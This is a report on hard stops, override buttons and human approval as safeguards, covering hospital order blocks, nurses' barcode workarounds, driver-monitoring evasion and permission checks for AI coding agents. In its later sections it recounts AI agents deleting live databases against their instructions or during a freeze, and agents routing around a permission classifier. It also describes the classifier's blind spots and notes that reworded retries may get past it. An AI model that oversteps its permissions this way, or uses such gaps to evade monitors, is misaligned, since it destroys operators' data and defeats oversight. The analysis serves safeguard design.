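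In 2010, Strom and colleagues published a randomized trial of a "nearly hard stop", software that blocked an order for the second of two drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. They assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals either to this software or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 percent) succeeded in the nearly hard stop group, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5 percent) in the other group.

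The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because the block had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others. Penn Medicine reports that the same board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block was so obviously effective that giving other clinicians only the usual practice would be unethical.

The researchers called the delays clinically important because the patients needed the drugs immediately. Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients came to harm, and *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) also describes the consequences as not detrimental. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) mentions the delays but no injuries. These accounts are compatible because a dangerous delay doesn't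 always cause harm. Even if one in three such delays caused serious harm, there would be about a 20 percent chance of seeing none in four cases.

The trial's measure of success favored the block. A doctor who gave up on a necessary order counted as a success, so the four delayed patients were probably among the 111. The measure may also have understated the success of the usual practice, since a doctor who changed a prescription after a pharmacist called half an hour later would have counted as a failure. It measured prescribing, not how many patients the block saved from bleeding.

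### What later reviews found

TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a Yale review of 32 articles on hard stops. Of the 15 studies on the delivery of care, 11 found an improvement, as did half of the studies on patients' health. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which a user can dismiss by entering a reason, and the hard stops did better in three. But no study compared how often the two kinds led to adverse events, so the review doesn't show whether the Philadelphia delays were typical.

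Ten studies in the review reported how users reacted, and three found poor acceptance and workarounds. One hospital put a hard stop in its note template to make doctors record the purpose of chemotherapy, but doctors avoided the template and recording didn't increase. In another study, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the alert threshold. In the third, many doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records. A false entry can be worse than an override, because the next doctor may rely on it.

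Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts in general, and most of the alerts interrupted the doctor. Prescribing improved in 58 of the studies. Only 11 reported how patients fared, and 7 of these found a benefit. Most of the studies were weak. For example, 40 of the 56 that weren't randomized didn't account for seasonal changes, which could by themselves alter what doctors prescribe. Alerts and blocks probably change what doctors order, but there is much less evidence about whether they help patients.

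### Barcodes on doorjambs

Before giving a drug, a nurse using a barcode system scans its package and the patient's wristband. The software compares both with the doctor's order and sounds an alert if they don't match. If a barcode won't scan, the nurse can override the check and record why.

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) reports a study of these systems at five American hospitals. The researchers watched nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and read override logs, and found 15 types of workaround. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts, doorjambs and supply cupboards, or wore them on their belts, so that they could scan them without going to the patient's bed. Some scanned one tablet's package several times instead of scanning each package, and some muted the alarms to avoid waking patients.

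The researchers traced these workarounds to 31 causes, including wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, drug barcodes covered by a label reminding staff to scan them, dead batteries, and computer carts too bulky for the rooms.

In one month of logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the drug check for 10.3 percent of the medicines they gave and the patient check 4.2 percent of the time. For 77 percent of the drug overrides, nurses said the barcode wouldn't scan. A nurse in a hurry could give that reason too, so the true share may be lower. These rates leave out many workarounds, because a copied barcode on a doorjamb scans normally and produces neither an alert nor an override.

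Koppel and colleagues found no malice in the workarounds and blamed many on poor design. They concluded that, with rare exceptions, "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it." This supports making the safe way the easiest way and counts against removing the override. A nurse whose patient has no readable wristband still has to give the drug, and if there were no official way to do so, the nurse would have one more reason to keep spare barcodes.

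The checks were still worth having. Over a year at the same four hospitals, nurses apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 alerts about a wrong drug or patient.

A Norwegian study shows how often a strict block on unscanned medicines would have stopped nurses who had done nothing wrong. In *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021) watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines to 213 patients on two wards. Staff departed from policy for 66 percent of patients when preparing the drugs, and nurses did so for 71 percent when giving them. Nurses left 259 medicines unscanned, but 196 of those had no barcode. When there was a barcode, they scanned it 91 percent of the time, though some admitted they were using the scanner because someone was watching.

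Software that refused every unscanned drug would therefore have blocked at least 22 percent of these doses until someone found or printed a label. The hospital would have to put barcodes on nearly all its drugs before it could sensibly remove the override. Scanning did stop nurses on these wards from giving 11 patients a wrongly prepared drug.

### Whether workarounds cause errors

Koppel and colleagues didn't measure errors or harm, so their study can't show whether the workarounds were dangerous. In a Dutch study, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) observed nurses giving 5,793 doses to 1,230 hospital patients and counted the errors. Nurses used a workaround in 66 percent of cases, and the odds of an error were about three times as high when they did (adjusted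 odds ratio 3.06, 95 percent confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). For example, if nurses made errors with 10 percent of doses when they followed the procedure, this ratio would mean errors with about 25 percent of doses when they used a workaround.

The two studies are consistent, because a workaround can be well-intentioned and still unsafe. A nurse can have a good reason to skip a scan, such as a missing wristband, but the patient still loses the protection of the check.

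The Dutch result still doesn't prove that workarounds cause errors. A busy shift could cause both, because a nurse with too many patients may skip scans and also forget doses. A later analysis of the same data, summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), linked workarounds to the time of the medication round, the kind of drug, how nurses gave it and the number of patients per nurse, all of which could plausibly affect errors too. The researchers adjusted their odds ratio for other factors, but they could only adjust for what observers recorded, and observers can't easily record how rushed or distracted a nurse is.

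The Dutch study's link between workarounds and errors is also less convincing because 78 percent of the errors were omissions, in which the patient didn't get the drug at all. Skipping a scan doesn't obviously cause an omission, since the scan checks a drug the nurse is already holding. On the Norwegian wards, 25 patients missed a drug because nobody had put it in the cart. A badly stocked cart can make a nurse miss one dose and improvise with the next, so omissions and workarounds would rise together even if neither caused the other. The link would be more convincing for wrong drugs and wrong doses, which a scan is meant to catch, but those were only 14 percent of the errors.

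*Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* compared error rates before and after a hospital introduced scanning along with machine-packed doses. Afterwards, nurses made errors with 13.0 percent of the medicines they scanned and 19.5 percent of those they didn't, and every potentially harmful error involved an unscanned medicine. The rate for unscanned medicines was the same as the rate for all medicines before the change, as we would expect if skipping the scan only loses its benefit. But the study had no control group, and the medicines that nurses didn't scan may have been harder to give correctly.

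A hospital could get better evidence on whether workarounds cause wrong-patient errors by fixing one obstacle, such as unreadable wristbands, on randomly chosen wards. If workarounds and errors both became less common on those wards but not on the others, the workarounds were probably causing some of the errors.

### Comparing the two mistakes

A safeguard can make two mistakes: allowing an action it should have blocked, and blocking one it should have allowed. To choose between a block with an override and one without, a designer only needs to consider the actions that people would override, because the two designs treat all other actions the same way. Let *w* be the share of those overrides that are wrong, *A* the average harm from wrongly allowing an action, and *B* the average harm from wrongly blocking one. Removing the override does less harm when

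*w* × *A* > (1 − *w*) × *B*

Let *w* be the share of overrides that are wrong, *A* the harm of wrongly allowing an action, and *B* the harm of wrongly blocking one. Keeping and removing the override cause equal expected harm when *w* equals *B* / (*A* + *B*), and the designer should remove it when *w* is higher. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If wrongly allowing an action is 99 times as harmful as wrongly blocking one, the threshold is 1 percent. People who argue about whether most overrides are wrong are arguing about *w*, but *A* and *B* can differ by a factor of thousands and often matter more.

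The Philadelphia trial allows a rough estimate of whether blocking a hospital order does more good than harm. Its block had an inconvenient override, so the trial compares a strong block, not an absolute one, with usual practice. At the usual practice's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have stopped an order. The block stopped 111, or about 85 more. If the four delays were its only wrong blocks, those 85 included 81 risky orders and 4 necessary ones. The block therefore did more good than harm unless wrongly blocking a necessary drug was, on average, over 20 times as harmful as allowing a risky order.

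If 2 percent of patients who take both drugs have a serious bleed, the block prevented about 1.6 bleeds. The four delays would outweigh this only if more than 40 percent of such delays caused equally serious harm. On these figures, the ethics board was probably too cautious. It could see the four patients who had waited, but nobody could identify the one or two who would have bled.

However, the estimate is sensitive to *w*. Penn Medicine says that about 300 patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. If 20 of the 85 blocked orders had been necessary and most of the delays had gone unnoticed, the block would have prevented only 1.3 bleeds. If just 7 percent of the delays had caused equally serious harm, the block would have done more harm than good.

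A hospital can also change *B* instead of only estimating it. If a pharmacist could release a blocked order within five minutes at any hour, a wrong block would do little harm, and the hospital could safely block many more orders.

### An agent that deletes a database

The harm from wrongly allowing an AI agent to delete a database can be very large. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It hit a credentials problem, found a digital key with broad permissions and used it to delete the company's live database, according to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*. The same command to the cloud provider, Railway, also deleted the backups stored with the database. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating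 Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, but the instructions didn't block the deletion.

The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive later helped restore data, but that a full reconstruction was expected to take weeks.

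Suppose a company blocks its agents from deleting live databases, and its developers would override the block 200 times a year if they could. All but one of these overrides would be justified, for example to remove a database that nobody uses any more. The remaining one would destroy customer records and take 1,000 hours of work to repair. Without an override, a developer has to ask an administrator to do the deletion, which takes an hour.

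The table compares this case with the same company after it has set up a backup that the agent can't reach, so that a wrong deletion sets the company back only 20 hours. It also includes the hospital order, with an assumed 10 percent chance that a delay causes harm as serious as a bleed.

| | Hospital order | Deletion, no safe backup | Deletion, safe backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong overrides | 81 of 85 | 1 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
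| Harm from wrongly allowing one | 0.02 serious injuries | 1,000 hours | 20 hours |
| Harm from wrongly blocking one | 0.1 serious injuries | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total harm with an override | 1.6 serious injuries | 1,000 hours | 20 hours |
| Total harm without an override | 0.4 serious injuries | 199 hours | 199 hours |
| Better choice | No override | No override | Override |

The company should let developers decide whether to override the block if it has a safe backup, and remove the override if it doesn't, even though 99.5 percent of overrides are justified. A company that finds an absolute block too disruptive may therefore do better to invest in backups than to argue with its developers about how careful they are.

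Sometimes almost every override would be wrong. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. An absolute block during a freeze would stop hardly any legitimate work, so the rule favors one even where the possible damage is modest.

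The rule assumes that nobody bypasses a block. If a developer gets around one by giving the agent an administrator's credential, the agent can probably also delete things unrelated to the block. The company should count this extra risk as part of the harm from wrongly blocking an action.

Averages can also obscure emergencies, like the night the engineer deleted old invoices to keep payments running, when an hour's wait for an administrator could have been very expensive. The company could set different rules for different deletions. It could make it impossible for an agent to delete a whole database or its backups, which is almost never urgent, and allow an override for deleting old rows after the software has saved a copy elsewhere.

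## Does human approval stop dangerous AI actions?

An override on deletions is only useful if the developer can tell a routine deletion from a disastrous one. Many legal and corporate rules for AI rely on people being able to make such judgments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that when an agent sends emails, moves money or changes live databases, reviewing its actions afterwards may be too late. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the paper argues, someone must be able to step in before the agent acts, for example through a confirmation prompt.

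Critics reply that constant approval requests slow the work and that people come to approve them out of habit, which gives false comfort. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than it has under the company's policy. The two sides disagree mainly about how often people notice a bad request. Anthropic published detailed figures on this from Claude Code in August 2026.

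### What users do with approval prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Nearly all the requests may be harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently read those more critically. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

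Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands. Anthropic says that 5 percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules for tools such as Python that allow nearly as much. Apart from these rules, 62 percent of users had either turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure combines different choices, since a user may click "don't ask again" for one harmless command. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, which is better evidence that people were giving up on prompts altogether.

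Developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent said the same. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more.

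Users who turn off approval prompts may still be watching the agent. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them it was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the study recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, its automated reviewer.

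The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time, and auto mode blocked it 89 percent of the time. The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for auto mode alone. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. Catching so few by chance would be unlikely, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognize.

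Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop may be because hasty testers get through more prompts and are therefore overrepresented among those who reached the fiftieth.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether the user has authorized them. As Anthropic explains, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker could have hidden instructions.

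The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to block an action, erring towards blocking. The second reasons step by step about whatever the first has flagged. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second stage cut false alarms on 10,000 real actions from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but raised misses from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

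When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, it stops. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks for them. To take such an action, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own prohibitions, but these work only if the classifier recognizes that an action falls under one.

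Manual approval resumes just after the agent has repeatedly tried something suspicious. The person reviewing its actions may do much better than the testers, because they have seen few prompts and know about the blocks. Anthropic doesn't report how often people refuse an action at that point.

Auto mode is now the default on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic, the leading critic of routine approval, still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

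### Weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that performed better. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no stake in the code, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also hasn't said how many harmless commands the testers refused or auto mode blocked in this study, and those figures are necessary for interpreting any seeded test.

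Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker still, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and anyone who followed Anthropic's advice would have used manual approval for the riskiest work. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

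The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, 5 of which did serious harm, and the systems flagged 80 manual sessions and 200 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.5 percent, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the number of unflagged sessions or assign users to a mode at random.

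Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behavior, but notes that auto mode still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through and asks for more independent testing. He worries most about prompt injection, such as a malicious software package with instructions to run a harmless-sounding setup command that steals data. Anthropic commissioned an outside test, without human reviewers, in which no prompt injection succeeded against its recent models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against those models with the permission checks off, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

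### What independent tests found

The first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), used requests that were clear in purpose but vague about limits, such as canceling "the stale jobs" on a shared computer. An agent handled 128 such requests and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, partly because it doesn't check edits inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files instead, and auto mode's classifier never saw the change. Even when auto mode did check actions that overstepped, it allowed 70 percent of them.

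Ji and colleagues say their result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested an older model. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and the same 128 requests. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. The checkers in two rival products, Codex and Qwen Code, approved 93 and 80 percent of forbidden actions.

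The checkers often lacked the information they needed. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that was not in the user's request or anything the agent had read. A user might ask an agent to delete old test files without saying that some of them belong to a colleague. When the researchers added a sentence stating whose files the agent could delete and where, Claude Code's checker missed 2 of the same 24 actions, compared with 16 in a repeat without that sentence. Wrongly blocked actions fell from 42 to 2 percent.

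A stronger model was no substitute for that sentence. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the checker wrongly blocked 134, up from 23.

A person might know who owns the files, which is a reason to ask for approval. But neither study had people review the same actions, so neither shows whether a developer would have noticed the colleague's name in a long command.

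One experiment outside software compared people with a partly automated system. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its instructions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those 7. In a second group, a model approved 8 routine actions and passed the other 10, including all 7 unauthorized ones, to the person. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the unauthorized actions and approved the rest.

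| Test | Reviewer | Bad actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testers | 13.6% | Not published |
| Anthropic | Auto mode | 89% | Not published |
| Ji and colleagues | Auto mode, older model | 19% | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues | Auto mode, newer model | 46% | 37% |
| Yan | People approving every action | 59.6% | 6% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the reviewers, because a "bad action" ranges from a clearly dangerous command to an unrequested phone call to an airport. Nearly everyone in Yan's study approved the call, whereas about a third of those who approved every action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. The participants also saw plain-language descriptions and at most 18 prompts, far fewer than a developer may see in a day. The tests suggest that people can catch some bad actions when prompts are few and readable,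 and that auto mode is much better at catching obvious dangers than breaches of unstated limits.

### Lessons from browser warnings

Browser makers faced a similar problem with warnings about dangerous websites. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users heeded most malware and phishing warnings, clicking through about a tenth of them in Firefox and a quarter in Chrome. But they clicked through 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appear because a harmless site has set up its certificate badly.

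People pay less attention to repeated warnings, even when the warnings are sound. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones. Participants heeded permission warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

Reviewers of AI-written code show a comparable trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have been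 writing better code, which would justify approving more of it with fewer comments.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" button goes against this advice because it turns one click made out of fatigue into a lasting rule. Attackers may also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

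### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice or request it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most, so adding such a step to every approval prompt would give developers another reason to turn the prompts off.

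Before the simulated day began, Yan's third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked only 97 of 245 unauthorized actions, or 40 percent, the worst result of the three groups. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorized actions that the assistant asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Recruitment may also explain some of the difference, since Yan later added participants to this group alone.

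The sentence that Yang and colleagues added worked much better, probably because it set limits for one task instead of a whole category of actions. However, the researchers used the correct answers to write it, and a busy developer might leave out the limit that matters. An agent could help by asking a specific question before it starts, such as "Should I delete only your files, or everyone's?" The user then has to supply a fact, which takes more thought than clicking "approve".

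### Which approvals are worth keeping

Asking a person to approve an action is worthwhile if the average harm prevented exceeds the effort of reading the prompt. The average harm prevented is the chance that the action is dangerous, times the chance that the person catches it, times the harm it would do. The table uses detection rates from Anthropic's test and invented figures for the chance of danger and the amount of harm. The last row counts only dangerous actions that a classifier would miss and a person would catch, which was 6 of 1,053 in the test.

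| | Routine command | Deletion of live data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is dangerous | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Harm if it goes ahead | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Average harm an approval prevents, without a classifier | 5 seconds | 81 minutes |
| Average harm an approval prevents, with a classifier | 0.2 seconds | 3.4 minutes |

If a prompt takes ten seconds to read, asking about routine commands wastes time, with or without a classifier. Asking before deleting live data is worthwhile either way, even if the person is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. This fits developers' preferences in the survey by Wu and colleagues, where 65 percent wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

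Dropping the routine prompts may also make people better at handling the rest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that asking for approval of every action can be less safe than asking for fewer approvals. As a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures, if a person catches 5 percent of dangerous actions after many prompts but 17 percent after few, a filter needs to show the person only about 30 percent of the dangerous actions for them to catch as many as before. This assumes that the number of prompts causes the whole difference in catch rates. In Yan's study, cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 brought no improvement, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

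The remaining prompts should show what an action would do. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the same command in two workspaces, but in one the command runs a harmful tool. No reviewer could tell the two cases apart from the command alone. The paper's system runs the command in an isolated copy and records the effects. An automated reviewer then compares the effects with the user's request. This reduced both harm and false alarms. A person could use the same information, since "deletes 41,200 invoices" is easier to judge than a line of code.

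Approving a plan can replace many smaller approvals, and the 39 percent rejection rate suggests that users take plans seriously. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in its details. A plan to "remove unused test databases" may be sensible even if the agent later enters the name of a live one. The company would still need a separate check when the agent runs the deletion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that whoever approves an action shouldn't be someone who benefits from it. A developer who wants to finish the task benefits, so the request to approve a deletion of live data should go to someone else.

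## Which lessons from machines and hospitals carry over to AI?

Nuclear crews and nurses asked a second person to confirm dangerous steps long before AI agents existed. Kroll and colleagues want AI developers to learn from such fields, and reject the assumption that AI is too new for traditional ideas about safety to work.

Most lessons from machines and hospitals concern how organizations treat risk, and those probably transfer well because AI companies consist of people too. Lessons about devices are less certain to transfer. A guard switch only has to detect whether a door is open, and it protects the worker who might defeat it. AI classifiers make mistakes, and users who defeat them often endanger other people. A switch may also stay in service for 20 years, whereas the model a classifier monitors may change within months. Unlike a guarded machine, an AI agent can look for other ways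 to act and find routes its operators left open, and it can act faster than anyone can review. People who download a model can also alter the safeguards inside it.

### Drivers who fool their cars

Among consumer AI products, partly automated cars have the longest record of owners defeating the safeguards. Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The car originally checked for this by sensing the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. Some drivers found the sensor easy to fool (AgriNews, 2023). A weight on the wheel produces a similar force, so it defeats the sensor much as a spare actuator taped to a guard switch defeats the switch. Companies sold weights for this use, and in 2018 NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, told the seller of one, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it.

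NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) analyzes 956 crashes. It excludes 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that Tesla had paired a "weak driver engagement system" with software that encouraged drivers to trust it too much. Like the German accident insurers, NHTSA treated foreseeable misuse as a design fault.

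In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars and sent them a software update meant to make the warnings more effective. By January 2026, almost 99 percent of the cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A company trying to replace the guards on old factory machines would be very unlikely to reach that percentage.

After the update reached the cars, NHTSA doubted that it had solved the problem and opened an inquiry in April 2024, citing 20 later crashes and its own preliminary tests. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the update and that drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA covered the camera inside the car, it found no difference in when the warnings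 began with the updated and older software. The test results are stronger evidence than the 20 crashes, because a crash count means little unless we know how far people drove.

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, also requires an attentive driver and has raised similar concerns. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited an NBC News report that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards when drivers block the camera or wear sunglasses or hats to interfere with it, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The videos suggest that some drivers still get past the monitoring, but they don't show how many.

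### How drivers adapt to attention reminders

Drivers can learn how long the car will wait, so most don't need a weight or a hat. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. When the car detected no force on the wheel, it first showed a silent message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, it added beeps, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

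The first two rows of the table give the study's estimates. The last two are rough calculations from its finding that drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of alerts in the first week and 43 percent in the fourth.

| Alerts per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminder only | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated to beeps or a lockout | 4.2 | 1.5 |
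| First reminder, hand already on the wheel | 210 | 142 |
| First reminder, both hands off | 52 | 189 |

Drivers had learned to respond to reminders before the alerts escalated, so a manager who tracked only the escalated alerts would have seen a 64 percent improvement. Meanwhile, drivers were taking their hands off the wheel more, looking away from the road more, and letting go again about a second sooner after each reminder.

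The count of first reminders is also misleading. It rose by only 26 percent, while reminders to drivers who had both hands off more than tripled. The difference arises because many early reminders were false alarms, since the sensor detects turning force, not touch. An AI company that counts warnings could be misled in the same way if it doesn't check a sample to see which were correct.

The lockouts seem to have had more effect. Four drivers were locked out 16 times in total, nine times in the first week and once in the last. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and the study had no comparison group without reminders, so it can't show how attentive these drivers would otherwise have been.

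The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, also found the problem among drivers using Volvo's system. After a month, letting go of the wheel completely was more than 12 times as common with the system on as in manual driving, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, IIHS president David Harkey says that if you train people to think paying attention means nudging the wheel, "that's exactly what they'll do". Approval prompts can similarly train developers to click "approve" just to make the prompt go away.

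### Safeguards that make mistakes

Tesla's wheel sensor gave false alarms because it measured a proxy for attention. The problem is worse for AI classifiers because they have to judge what a person means. A guard switch can break, but a classifier will make some errors even when it works as designed.

Unlike a locked gate, which stays locked however often a worker pulls it, an AI classifier may give a different answer on another try. Suppose a classifier misses 11 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's did in its test, and someone tries five differently worded versions of one command. If the misses were independent, at least one version would get through 44 percent of the time. A classifier that blocks one version will probably block similar ones, so the real figure should be lower. The risk is still a good reason to limit repeated attempts, as auto mode does.

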